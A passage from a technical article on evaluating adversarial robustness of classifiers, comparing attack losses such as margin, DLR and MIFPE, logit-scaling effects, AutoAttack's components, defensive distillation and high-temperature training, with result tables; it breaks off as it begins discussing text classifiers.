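where K is the number of classes and t is the training time. The weight sits inside a logarithm, so it takes a very large weight to raise the lead much. An image with ten times the weight of another ends up with a lead only about 2.3 larger. But GAIRAT's weights can differ by a factor of 22,000, and in this model the neglected image's lead would then be 10 smaller, which is more than the average lead under standard adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues had used a milder setting, λ = 3, in which the most guarded images counted about 56 times less than the most attackable ones. The easy images lost their leads even so.

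A small lead is not in itself a weakness, because dividing all the logits by 10 would shrink every lead without changing a decision. The lead matters in relation to how fast the logits can change. Let L_i be the most that logit i can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance. No perturbation within ε can then make wrong class i overtake the true class y if

z_y − z_i > (L_i + L_y) · ε

Multiplying the logits by α scales both sides of this condition equally, so whether an image meets it does not depend on α. The true values of L are very hard to compute for a deep network, so Kanai and colleagues used the length of each logit's gradient at the image instead, which gives an estimate but not a guarantee. By this estimate, more images failed the condition under most of the reweighting defences than under standard adversarial training, because those defences had smaller leads and larger maximum logit gradients.

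Their own alternative keeps cross-entropy for the easier images and uses another loss for the hardest ones (40% of each batch on the ResNet-18):

−z_y + log(1 + exp(z_1)) + … + log(1 + exp(z_K))

This "one-versus-the-rest" loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified case it eventually doubles the lead, whatever the weights, and in real training on CIFAR-10 the ratio was 1.87. Setting α = 2 also doubles the lead, so a larger lead alone is not evidence of robustness. But here the gradients did not grow in proportion, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4% on the ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.1% on the wider network. Concentrating on difficult images may therefore still be worthwhile, though the gain is much smaller than GAIRAT's first appeared to be.

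### A later paper that reverses the scaling

Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2024), describe the GAIRAT result backwards. They write that methods like GAIRAT can increase the size of the logits, and that scaling the logits down produces strong attacks on GAIRAT. But Hitaj and colleagues, whom they cite for this, scaled the logits up. The measured leads also contradict the claim that GAIRAT can increase the size of the logits.

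The mix-up is understandable, because the 2021 report relies on an experiment in which the logits really were too large. But a tester who followed Jain and Dutta's description and tried only values of α below 1 would probably conclude, wrongly, that GAIRAT was robust.

The error does not undermine their main argument, which concerns rounding in the softmax functions inside a vision transformer. They did scale down the inputs to those functions. With a factor of 0.01 in every attention block, the accuracy of an adversarially trained transformer on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD fell from 61.10% to 59.43%. Unlike scaling the final logits, this changes the model's decisions, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.43% to 87.01%. Some images that fool the scaled copy may therefore not fool the original.

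### The developers' defence

In the conclusion of their paper, revised in 2021, Zhang and colleagues concede that GAIRAT resists PGD very well but some other attacks less well, and they argue that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to resist all of them. They cite another 2021 paper for this, not the report by Hitaj and colleagues, so the passage is only an indirect reply to the scaled attack.

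This is reasonable as a general principle, since a model trained against small changes to every pixel may well fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few. But the scaled and margin-loss attacks both search the same set of images as the PGD used in training. Adversarial training is supposed to protect against the worst image in that set, whichever algorithm finds it.

Standard adversarial training is also a useful control. Kanai and colleagues trained it on the same kind of PGD attack as GAIRAT, with the same loss, and it had no more exposure to AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, switching the test attack from PGD to AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 4.5 points and GAIRAT's by 24.3. The mismatch between training and testing affects both methods, so it cannot explain a difference that large.

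### AutoAttack with and without extra data

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that their retrained model would be vulnerable to AutoAttack but had not tested it. The results of Kanai and colleagues confirmed this in 2022. The GAIRAT paper reports an AutoAttack result of nearly 60%, but for a different model, so both results are sound.

| Model | Extra images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
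| GAIRAT, ResNet-18 | none | 78.7% | 37.7% |
| Standard, ResNet-18 | none | 81.6% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT, WRN-34-10 | none | 83.0% | 41.8% |
| Standard, WRN-34-10 | none | 85.6% | 51.9% |
| GAIR-RST, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| RST, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.69% | 59.53% |

When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, GAIRAT was about ten points less robust than standard adversarial training and two to three points less accurate on unaltered images. This result removes GAIRAT's apparent evidence against a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

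The model that scored nearly 60% is GAIR-RST, which adds GAIRAT's weighting to robust self-training (RST), a 2019 method. RST uses 500,000 additional photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Adding the weighting raised the score by 0.11 percentage points over plain RST, or 11 of the 10,000 test images, so almost all of the robustness came from RST and its extra data.

GAIR-RST also weights its images differently. With ω for the weight from the tanh formula, the part of its loss that concerns attacked images is

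ω · (penalty on the PGD image) + (1 − ω) · (penalty on the Carlini–Wagner image)

where each penalty measures how much the model's output changes under that attack. The two weights always add up to 1. A guarded image therefore keeps its full influence on training, and GAIR-RST simply learns from a different attack on it. This removes the feature of GAIRAT that most plausibly shrank the leads, and it also trains the model on an attack that follows the margin.

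RobustBench lists this model, with its 59.64% result, under the title of the GAIRAT paper. A reader who looks up GAIRAT there could easily mistake the figure for a refutation of the scaled attack, but Hitaj and colleagues never tested this model.

In April 2026, GAIR-RST ranked 35th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 limit. WRN-94-16, a much larger network from 2024 trained with 300 million synthetic images, ranked first with 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as the leading model. MeanSparse, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%. MeanSparse has a component that blocks useful gradients, and the lower figure comes from an attack that replaces this component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The newest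 entries on the list date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

Much of the progress since GAIRAT has come from training on synthetic images. A 2023 model with the same WRN-28-10 design as GAIR-RST reached 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack using 20 million synthetic images, and a 2024 model with the same design and number of synthetic images reached 67.73%.

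## Using a loss that does not depend on scale

A sweep over α repeats the whole attack at each scale, and one scale rarely suits every image. A tester can avoid the sweep by giving PGD a loss whose gradient points in the same direction at every α. Several losses have this property, but they weight the incorrect classes differently, so one can succeed on an image where another fails.

### The margin loss

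Multiplying the logits by α multiplies the margin loss and every entry of its gradient by α. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it takes the same steps at α = 0.01 as at α = 100. The margin loss also avoids the rounding in softmax. Croce and Hein note that an extreme scale could in principle still mask the gradient, but α would have to shrink the entries to around 10⁻⁴⁰ before they were rounded to zero in float32.

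Scale still affects attacks that use the size of the loss. Carlini and Wagner's original attack minimizes the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty based on the margin, so a larger α gives the penalty more weight.

As an earlier section showed, the main weakness of the margin loss is that it follows only the runner-up class, even when another class's decision boundary is closer.

### The difference of logits ratio

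Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to cancel the scale completely. Write z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) for the logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −( z_y − max(z_i : i ≠ y) ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

The numerator is the margin, and α multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the model is wrong.

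The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For a correctly classified image, let r = (z_y − z_(2)) / (z_y − z_(3)), which lies between 0 and 1. Differentiating gives

∇DLR = ( ∇z_(2) − r∇z_(3) − (1 − r)∇z_y ) / (z_y − z_(3))

The attack raises the runner-up's logit and lowers those of the true class and the third class. Croce and Hein intended this, since it favours images where the runner-up's logit equals the true class's and is well above the third's. But if the second and third classes are nearly tied, r is close to 1, and the attack mostly separates these two wrong classes and hardly lowers the true logit.

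DLR needs at least three classes. With two, there is no z_(3), and using z_(2) in its place would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, with a gradient of zero. That is why the ballot study kept only the numerator. The targeted version, which aims at a chosen wrong class t, needs four:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

Without the fourth logit, this loss would also be constant whenever t was the third class. Both versions depend only on the few logits in their formulas.

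### Dividing each image's logits by their own gap

MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", is the cross-entropy attack from an earlier section that rescales each image's logits at every step so that the top two differ by exactly 1. Two of the researchers behind the 2025 study by Yu and colleagues published it in 2023. With Δ for the gap between the top two logits,

MIFPE = CE(z / Δ)

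The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With a gap of 1, a correctly classified image never comes near the range where softmax loses part of the gradient, so every wrong class keeps some influence on it.

The weighting changes as the attack advances. The image from an earlier section has a true logit of 30, a runner-up at 0.2 and eight other classes at 0, so Δ is 29.8 and each wrong class gets about 11% of the gradient's direction. If the attack lowers the true logit to 0.25 and the other logits don't change, Δ falls to 0.05 and the runner-up's share rises to 87%. MIFPE therefore starts by lowering the true logit relative to all the wrong classes and ends by concentrating on the closest one, which no fixed α can do.

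However, MIFPE does not always sharpen the direction. In the ten-class example with logits of 1.0, 0.8 and eight at 0.5, the runner-up's share is only 36%. The multiplier 1/Δ also grows without limit as the top two logits approach a tie, so the code needs a floor for Δ.

Nothing in the theory required a gap of exactly 1, and Yu and colleagues set out to derive a better value. Their successor loss, T-MIFPE, multiplies the logits by c = t/Δ and chooses t to make the rounding error as small as possible relative to the gradient. They take the worst-case error as fixed (2⁻²³ for float32), so the relative error is smallest when the size factor c(1 − p_y) is largest. Let B be the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_(1))) over all classes, and S the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_(1). Setting the derivative to zero gives

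t* = Δ · B · (B − 1) / (−S)

B and S depend on t, so the attack has to solve this equation numerically before every step. For two classes, the equation reduces to t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives t* ≈ 1.28 whatever the logits are. The derivation optimises only numerical precision and does not show that t* gives the wrong classes the most useful weights.

### One set of logits at two scales

Yu and colleagues use ten logits as an example: 3.8 for the true class, 3.6 for the runner-up, 2.5 for the third class, and 1.7, 0.8, 0.4, −0.9, −1.3, −1.5 and −2.1 for the rest. The table shows each loss for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10. The last two columns give the weights of the true, runner-up and third logits in the gradient, leaving out any shared factor.

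| Loss | Value at α = 1 | Value at α = 10 | Weights at α = 1 | Weights at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.84 | 0.13 | −1, 0.62, 0.21 | −1, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Margin | −0.20 | −2.00 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85, 1, −0.15 | −0.85, 1, −0.15 |
| MIFPE | 0.31 | 0.31 | −1, 0.996, 0.004 | −1, 0.996, 0.004 |

Only the cross-entropy gradient changes direction. The margin loss and its gradient become ten times larger, while the DLR and MIFPE losses and their gradients stay the same.

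For these logits, t* is about 1.27, so T-MIFPE multiplies the original logits by 6.4, while MIFPE multiplies them by 5. This raises the runner-up's share from 99.6% to 99.9%, which is too small a change to affect many signs in the gradient.

### Cosines in place of logits

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale one layer earlier. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each logit from a list of features h and a list of weights w_k:

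z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k + b_k

Here θ_k is the angle between the features and the weights for class k, and b_k is a constant. Multiplying the logits by α scales the weights and constants but does not change the angles. The attack, SI-PGD, therefore applies cross-entropy to s · cos θ_k, with s = 15. This limits every gap to 30, which prevents a zero gradient but does not fully exclude the distorted range above 17.

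On seven adversarially trained networks at the 8/255 limit, 20 steps of SI-PGD left robust accuracy 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than PGD on the cross-entropy did, and 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than PGD on the margin loss did.

Cosines define a different classifier from the logits because they ignore the length of each class's weight vector. Suppose the features have length 1, two classes have weight vectors of lengths 1 and 2 with no bias terms, and their cosines are 0.6 and 0.4. The logits are then 0.6 and 0.8, so the model predicts the second class even though the first has the higher cosine. An attack on the cosines can therefore move the input toward the wrong decision boundary.

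SI-PGD can overstate robustness even more when the defence also trains on the cosines. Xu and colleagues added a cosine-based term to TRADES and raised the scale s in training from 10 to 60. Accuracy under SI-PGD rose from 53.34% to 58.47%, but it fell from 53.21% to 52.20% under the margin loss and from 50.05% to 49.06% under AutoAttack. Judged by SI-PGD alone, the model would have seemed five points more robust, when it had probably become slightly less so.

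### How much the choice of loss matters

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Each attack had 100 steps and five starts. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

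The results behind these averages vary widely across networks. Under APGD, three networks account for about three quarters of the difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss. On one of them, accuracy was 85.58% with cross-entropy and almost zero with the margin loss. For most of the others, the two losses gave results within a few points of each other, and sometimes cross-entropy did better.

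DLR's advantage over the margin loss is even more concentrated, coming entirely from five networks on which the margin loss left accuracy up to 27 points higher than DLR did under APGD. On the other 38, the margin loss was slightly stronger on average. Croce and Hein preferred DLR because its worst failures were smaller. When they compared the best result for each loss across all their PGD versions on each network, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

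Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on 30 networks from 2018 to 2021, with one run of 100 steps per loss. DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all 30, though usually by less than a point. Their set included none of the five networks on which DLR had done better in 2020. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the networks. The last column is the lowest figure on RobustBench, from a set of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

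| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ limit, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack using a small fraction of the steps. On the other network, MMA, the gap was more than seven points, so a tester cannot rely on T-MIFPE alone.

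T-MIFPE reduced accuracy more than MIFPE on 22 networks, tied with it on six and reduced it less on both ImageNet networks. The largest improvement was 0.19 points. Deriving t* therefore adds very little to the benefit of dividing by the gap.

Results on newer networks are similar. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity looked for the best single untargeted attack, meaning one that accepts any wrong class. Their first variant takes the initial gradient from the cross-entropy and then runs APGD on DLR. Their second, A+, replaces the first few DLR steps with steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table gives results for four networks of the same design, all trained with a 2023 method that uses synthetic images.

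| Dataset (classes) | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | A+ | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| SVHN (10) | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy by about 2 points with ten classes, but by 4.5 points with 100 and 4.9 with 200. A cross-entropy gradient spread over many wrong classes would produce this pattern, although the datasets differ in other ways.

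A+ was the strongest untargeted attack on all 12 networks in the study. It came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on 11 of them, and on the four in the table it took a seventh to a fifth as long. Reversing the order, with DLR first and then cross-entropy, did worse than DLR alone in every case Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried.

The DLR gradient may explain why a cross-entropy start helps. On an unaltered image, the gap between the true logit and the wrong ones is often much larger than the gaps among the wrong ones. r is then close to 1, so DLR hardly lowers the true logit at first, whereas cross-entropy lowers it at full weight. The study did not include the margin loss or MIFPE, which also give the true logit full weight, so it doesn't establish that its hybrid is the best choice for untargeted attacks.

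A reimplementation of the hybrid should reset APGD's record of the best loss when it switches from cross-entropy to DLR. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image, so the DLR loss of such an image could never exceed a record carried over from cross-entropy.

### A separate margin for each wrong class

The minimum-margin attack addresses the weakness of following only the runner-up. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, choose a wrong class t, keep it fixed for a whole run, and maximize

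z_t − z_y

The direction of this gradient doesn't depend on α. The attack targets the wrong classes one at a time, in descending order of their probability on the unaltered image, and moves to the next only if the run fails. With 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 51.36% of images, compared with 49.13% for the ordinary margin loss and 48.27% for cross-entropy.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether rescaling this loss would help. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack using plain logits succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 test images. All six rescaled versions succeeded on fewer, and targeted DLR ranked sixth of the seven with 5,078. It succeeded on two images where the plain-logit attack failed, but failed on 143 where that attack succeeded. For ℓ∞ PGD, dividing by other logits could only change the direction of the steps, and here that change made the attack weaker.

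On CIFAR-100, targeting only the three highest-ranked wrong classes achieved 99.49% of the successes of targeting all 99, in 3.11% of the time. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the three-class attack reduced accuracy to 46.69%, compared with 46.43% for AutoAttack, using about 3% of the computation. The three-class attack will miss an adversarial example if the only wrong class it could reach ranks fourth or lower.

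### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack pools the results of four attacks that fail for different reasons.

| Part | What it does | Effort per image | Can α change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | raises the cross-entropy | 100 steps from one start | yes |
| APGD-T | raises targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine classes | no |
| FAB-T | looks for the smallest successful perturbation | 100 steps for each of nine classes | no |
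| Square Attack | tries random square patches, without gradients | 5,000 queries | no, if it reads the logits |

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best image so far. These rules only compare loss values with each other, so they add no dependence on scale beyond what the loss already has.

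FAB treats the boundary with the target class as flat near the current image. It projects both the current image and the original onto that boundary and moves to a point between the two projections. Once the image crosses the boundary, FAB moves it 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, which gradually shrinks the perturbation. In their paper on FAB, Croce and Hein prove that its output does not depend on α, because α cancels out of each estimated distance. Without any rescaling, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the CIFAR-10 defence that kept 2.5% after they divided its logits by a million.

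Square Attack keeps a random change whenever it lowers the true class's lead. The result of that comparison is the same at every α unless the attack has access only to rounded probabilities.

Combining the attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured how far each attack in the combination fell short of the best one on each network. The worst shortfall was 89 percentage points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and less than 12 for APGD-T. APGD-CE's worst case was that same defence, where it left 89.48% accuracy and both targeted attacks left none. FAB-T's worst case was a network with a discontinuous output, where it found no adversarial examples and Square Attack did best.

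Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy loss because it works well on randomized defences. When the model's answer varies between queries, an image just over the decision boundary may fool it only some of the time. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability, so the model misclassifies the image more often. On one such defence, accuracy fell to 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 15.88% under APGD with DLR.

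The standard version does not suit models with few classes, because the targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes and attacking nine targets requires at least ten. A tester whose model has fewer classes has to use the plain targeted margin loss instead and reduce the number of targets.

### Imbalanced gradients

On some models, the margin loss steers attacks in the wrong direction even though the gradients are neither zero nor diffuse. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the loss's two terms, one of which raises the highest wrong logit, z_max, while the other lowers the true logit, z_y. If the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions, the larger one determines the direction of every step, and following it may not produce an adversarial example.

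Suppose an image has a single value x, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 either way. Raising x lowers the true logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin loss therefore rises at a rate of 2, so PGD moves to x = +2. If the true logit soon levels off in that direction, the model may still be right at x = +2. But the wrong logit may climb steeply towards x = −2 and overtake the true logit there. An attack that followed only the wrong logit would have found that error.

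Changing α does not help, because α multiplies both terms equally. Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio, which also doesn't depend on α. Using only the entries where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs, they sum the absolute values of the combined gradient where z_max is the stronger term, do the same where −z_y is stronger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. For example, if the two terms' gradients are (+1, −4) at one entry and (−2, +1) at another, the combined gradients are −3 and −1, and the ratio is 3.

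A high ratio is a warning, but it does not predict how far a test will overestimate robustness. A more direct check is to run PGD on z_max alone. This attack was weaker than the full margin loss on an ordinary adversarially trained network, as expected with half the information, but stronger on four other defences. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, in which training aims for less than 100% probability on the true class, as a major cause.

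Their margin decomposition attack uses each term separately before combining them:

1. For the first part of a run, maximize z_max alone on even-numbered restarts and −z_y alone on odd-numbered ones.
2. For the remaining steps, maximize the full margin, z_max − z_y.

The first stage moves the image out of the region where one term dominates, and the second pushes it towards an actual error. Of 17 defences published from 2018 onwards, six had accuracy more than two points lower than under the best previous single attack.

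DLR's lead in 2020 came from five networks that used the same four defences. DLR probably succeeded on them because it gives the true logit a weight of only 1 − r, which weakens the dominant term. On one of them, trained by adversarial interpolation, APGD left about 64% accuracy with the margin loss, 49.40% with DLR and 37.54% with targeted DLR. Cancelling the scale can't explain DLR's advantage over the margin loss, because the direction of the margin loss's gradient was already independent of scale.

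### Choosing a loss

With two classes, all the losses that work give the same gradient direction, apart from rounding error. The margin loss is the simplest, and extra computation is better used for restarts and gradient-free attacks. With three classes, a tester can run the targeted margin loss against each of the two wrong classes.

With more classes, the choice of attack depends on the compute budget. For a quick check during development, a single run of MIFPE, or of cross-entropy followed by DLR, comes close to AutoAttack's result on most adversarially trained networks. Using targeted margin losses for the three highest-scoring wrong classes takes up to three times as much compute, but it makes the attack less likely to pursue one class when another is easier to reach. A published result should include AutoAttack, and also a run of margin decomposition if training used smoothed labels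 or otherwise altered the targets.

The choice of loss also depends on the model's confidence. If the true class's logit leads by more than 17, the tester should not rely on unscaled cross-entropy in float32. If all the logits are close together, a margin loss, targeted or not, is safer than MIFPE, which can leave the gradient spread across many classes.

A sweep over α is still useful when the attack code has cross-entropy built in, or when the tester wants to know why an earlier result was too high. It may also succeed on a few extra images, because each scale weights the wrong classes differently, but the gain can be tiny. In the test by Gao and colleagues, each of the six rescaled losses succeeded on at most five images where the attack with plain logits had failed.

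Models with imbalanced gradients may be an exception. When α is large enough for float32 to drop the true-class term from the cross-entropy gradient, the remaining gradient points almost entirely towards raising the runner-up logit, which is the z_max objective from the first stage of margin decomposition. A large α that would spoil the attack on most models could therefore help on these, though a tester who suspects imbalanced gradients can maximize z_max directly.

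## Judging training methods that change confidence

Several training methods make a classifier far more or far less confident, and developers have reported that some of them also make it more robust. Rescaling a finished model's logits doesn't change its decisions, so any gain in robust accuracy comes from the attack failing. But training at a different scale may move the decision boundary, so some of the gain may be real, and the tester has to measure how much.

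### Why training at a different scale can move the boundary

Suppose a developer divides the logits by a temperature T in the training loss and removes the division after training. Training can cancel the division by making the weights and biases of the network's last layer T times larger. The network then has the same loss and makes the same decisions as one trained at T = 1. In theory, therefore, a higher temperature does not favor a different decision boundary.

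In practice, training starts from small random weights, stops after a limited number of steps and often penalises large weights. A high temperature shrinks the early gradients and spreads them evenly over the wrong classes, so training can produce a different model. Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 at several temperatures. Accuracy on unaltered images was 74.58% at T = 1 and 78.27% at T = 30. Rescaling a finished model cannot change its accuracy, so the two networks must make different decisions.

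A change in the decision boundary can make a model more or less robust, and a tester can't determine which from the temperature alone. To find out, the tester needs to compare the new model with an ordinary one under attacks that work at both logit scales.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in the mid-2010s. It has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with its logits divided by T.
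2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and save its probabilities as "soft labels". For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Deploy the second network at T = 1.

The soft labels were supposed to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. However, the last step also makes the network extremely confident. During training, the network learns logits about T times larger than usual to make up for being divided by T, and at deployment the softmax no longer divides them. On MNIST with T = 100, the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

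The defence appeared to work very well when its developers tested it with JSMA, an attack that tries to make the model predict a chosen wrong class by changing as few pixels as possible. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and about 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, restored the attack by dividing the logits by the training temperature before softmax. For a network trained at T = 100, this meant attacking a copy with α = 1/T = 0.01. They also changed how the attack ranked pixels and had it modify one pixel at a time instead of two. The new attack made the distilled network predict the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and needed more pixels, although Carlini and Wagner warn that they had tuned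 it for distilled networks.

They made three changes at once, so the 96.4% does not measure the effect of scaling alone. But the division was essential, because the softmax gradients were zero without it.

JSMA also has a version that takes its gradients from the logits without computing softmax. It failed on distilled networks too, and Carlini and Wagner again blame the larger logits. This explanation cannot be complete, because that version ranks pixels by a product of two sums of logit gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the attack worked on the ordinary network and failed on the distilled one, distillation must have changed more than the scale of the logits.

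In a longer paper from the same year, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the boundary had moved. They attacked ordinary and distilled networks with their own methods, which use the logits directly, and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the perturbation needed to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Dataset | Measure of size | Ordinary network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
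|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no robustness. Their MNIST results support this: across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, they found no relation between temperature and the ℓ2 distance to adversarial examples (a correlation of −0.05). The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because distillation increased the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances by about 80%. Even so, the resulting ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is below the usual limit of 0.031, so an attacker could still get a typical image classified as a chosen class.

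Dividing by T did not fix every attack. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A tester who had tried only that attack, with and without scaling, would have concluded that the defence worked.

Carlini and Wagner also tested the distilled network on images they had crafted on an ordinary network, which misclassified them by a wide margin. When the target class's logit led by 40 on the ordinary network, the distilled network misclassified all of the images too. Between two ordinary networks, a lead of about 20 was enough for the images to transfer.

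### High-temperature training of image classifiers

Xuan and colleagues kept the high temperature but dropped the teacher and the soft labels. They divided the logits by T in the training loss and used no adversarial examples in training. They then deployed and attacked the network at T = 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | C&W attack |
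|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 27.79 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At T = 100, PGD changed the outcome for fewer than 1% of images. That result would put a network with no adversarial training about 19 points above the best model on RobustBench. With the same perturbation limit, the C&W attack reduced accuracy to 37.32%, so at least 57% of the test images had adversarial examples that PGD missed.

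Xuan and colleagues used only PGD-20 and C&W attacks. They did not run AutoAttack, craft adversarial images on another network, or divide the logits by the training temperature. They argue that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients at full strength and so reveals the model's true sensitivity.

During training, the network's logits were divided by 100 before softmax. At T = 1 that division no longer shrinks the gradient, but softmax receives logits 100 times larger than it did in training. If the true class leads by 5 after the division, it leads by 500 at deployment, and in float32 the whole gradient is zero once the lead exceeds about 103. An attack at T = 1 therefore repeats the condition that made the original tests of defensive distillation fail.

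This explanation fits the table's sudden jump in accuracy under PGD, from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30. If typical leads were between about 3.4 and 10 after division by T in training, they would be below 103 at deployment for T = 10 and above it for T = 30.

Xuan and colleagues offer a different account. They observe that high-temperature training places an image's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, leaving PGD without a clear target class, which could make the gradient's direction diffuse. They also write that the gradient hardly includes the true class when that class has a probability near 1. As an earlier section showed, the true class's term disappears only when the computer rounds its probability to 1, so this part of their account describes the rounding error.

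They acknowledge that the model does not resist targeted attacks, but report no figures. They count the DLR loss and FAB as targeted, because both aim at a particular wrong class, and set them aside. But all these attacks search the same set of permitted images, as in the GAIRAT case, so the model's resistance to attacks that spread their effort over every class reflects a weakness in those attacks rather than robustness.

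The remaining 37.32% isn't good evidence of robustness either. PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the networks trained at T = 1 and T = 0.1, but the C&W attack left 19.19% and 27.79%, respectively. At T = 1, it therefore missed adversarial examples for about a fifth of the test images. Its results can also differ by almost nine points between two networks that both have a robust accuracy of zero. The natural retest would be PGD with the logits divided by 100, which takes no more computation than the PGD run in the table.

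The same study tried the idea in adversarial training, dividing the logits by T for unaltered images only. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% at T = 1 to 49.16% at T = 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. Xuan and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no other attack on these models. The gain needs to be tested under a stronger attack, because GAIRAT's larger gain under PGD-20 did not hold under one.

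The gains on unaltered images are more reliable because measuring them doesn't involve an attack. The CIFAR-10 network was also slightly more accurate on images with ordinary corruptions, with 74.93% accuracy at T = 30 and 72.53% at T = 1. High-temperature training may be worth using for these gains alone.

### High-temperature training of text classifiers

Raina and colleagues tried almost the same training method on text, but rescaled the finished models before judging their robustness. They trained DeBERTa on film reviews at T = 200, deployed it at T = 1, and calibrated a copy of each model for the attacks. The baseline below differs slightly from the one in the earlier section because here they also rescaled every training gradient to the same length. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

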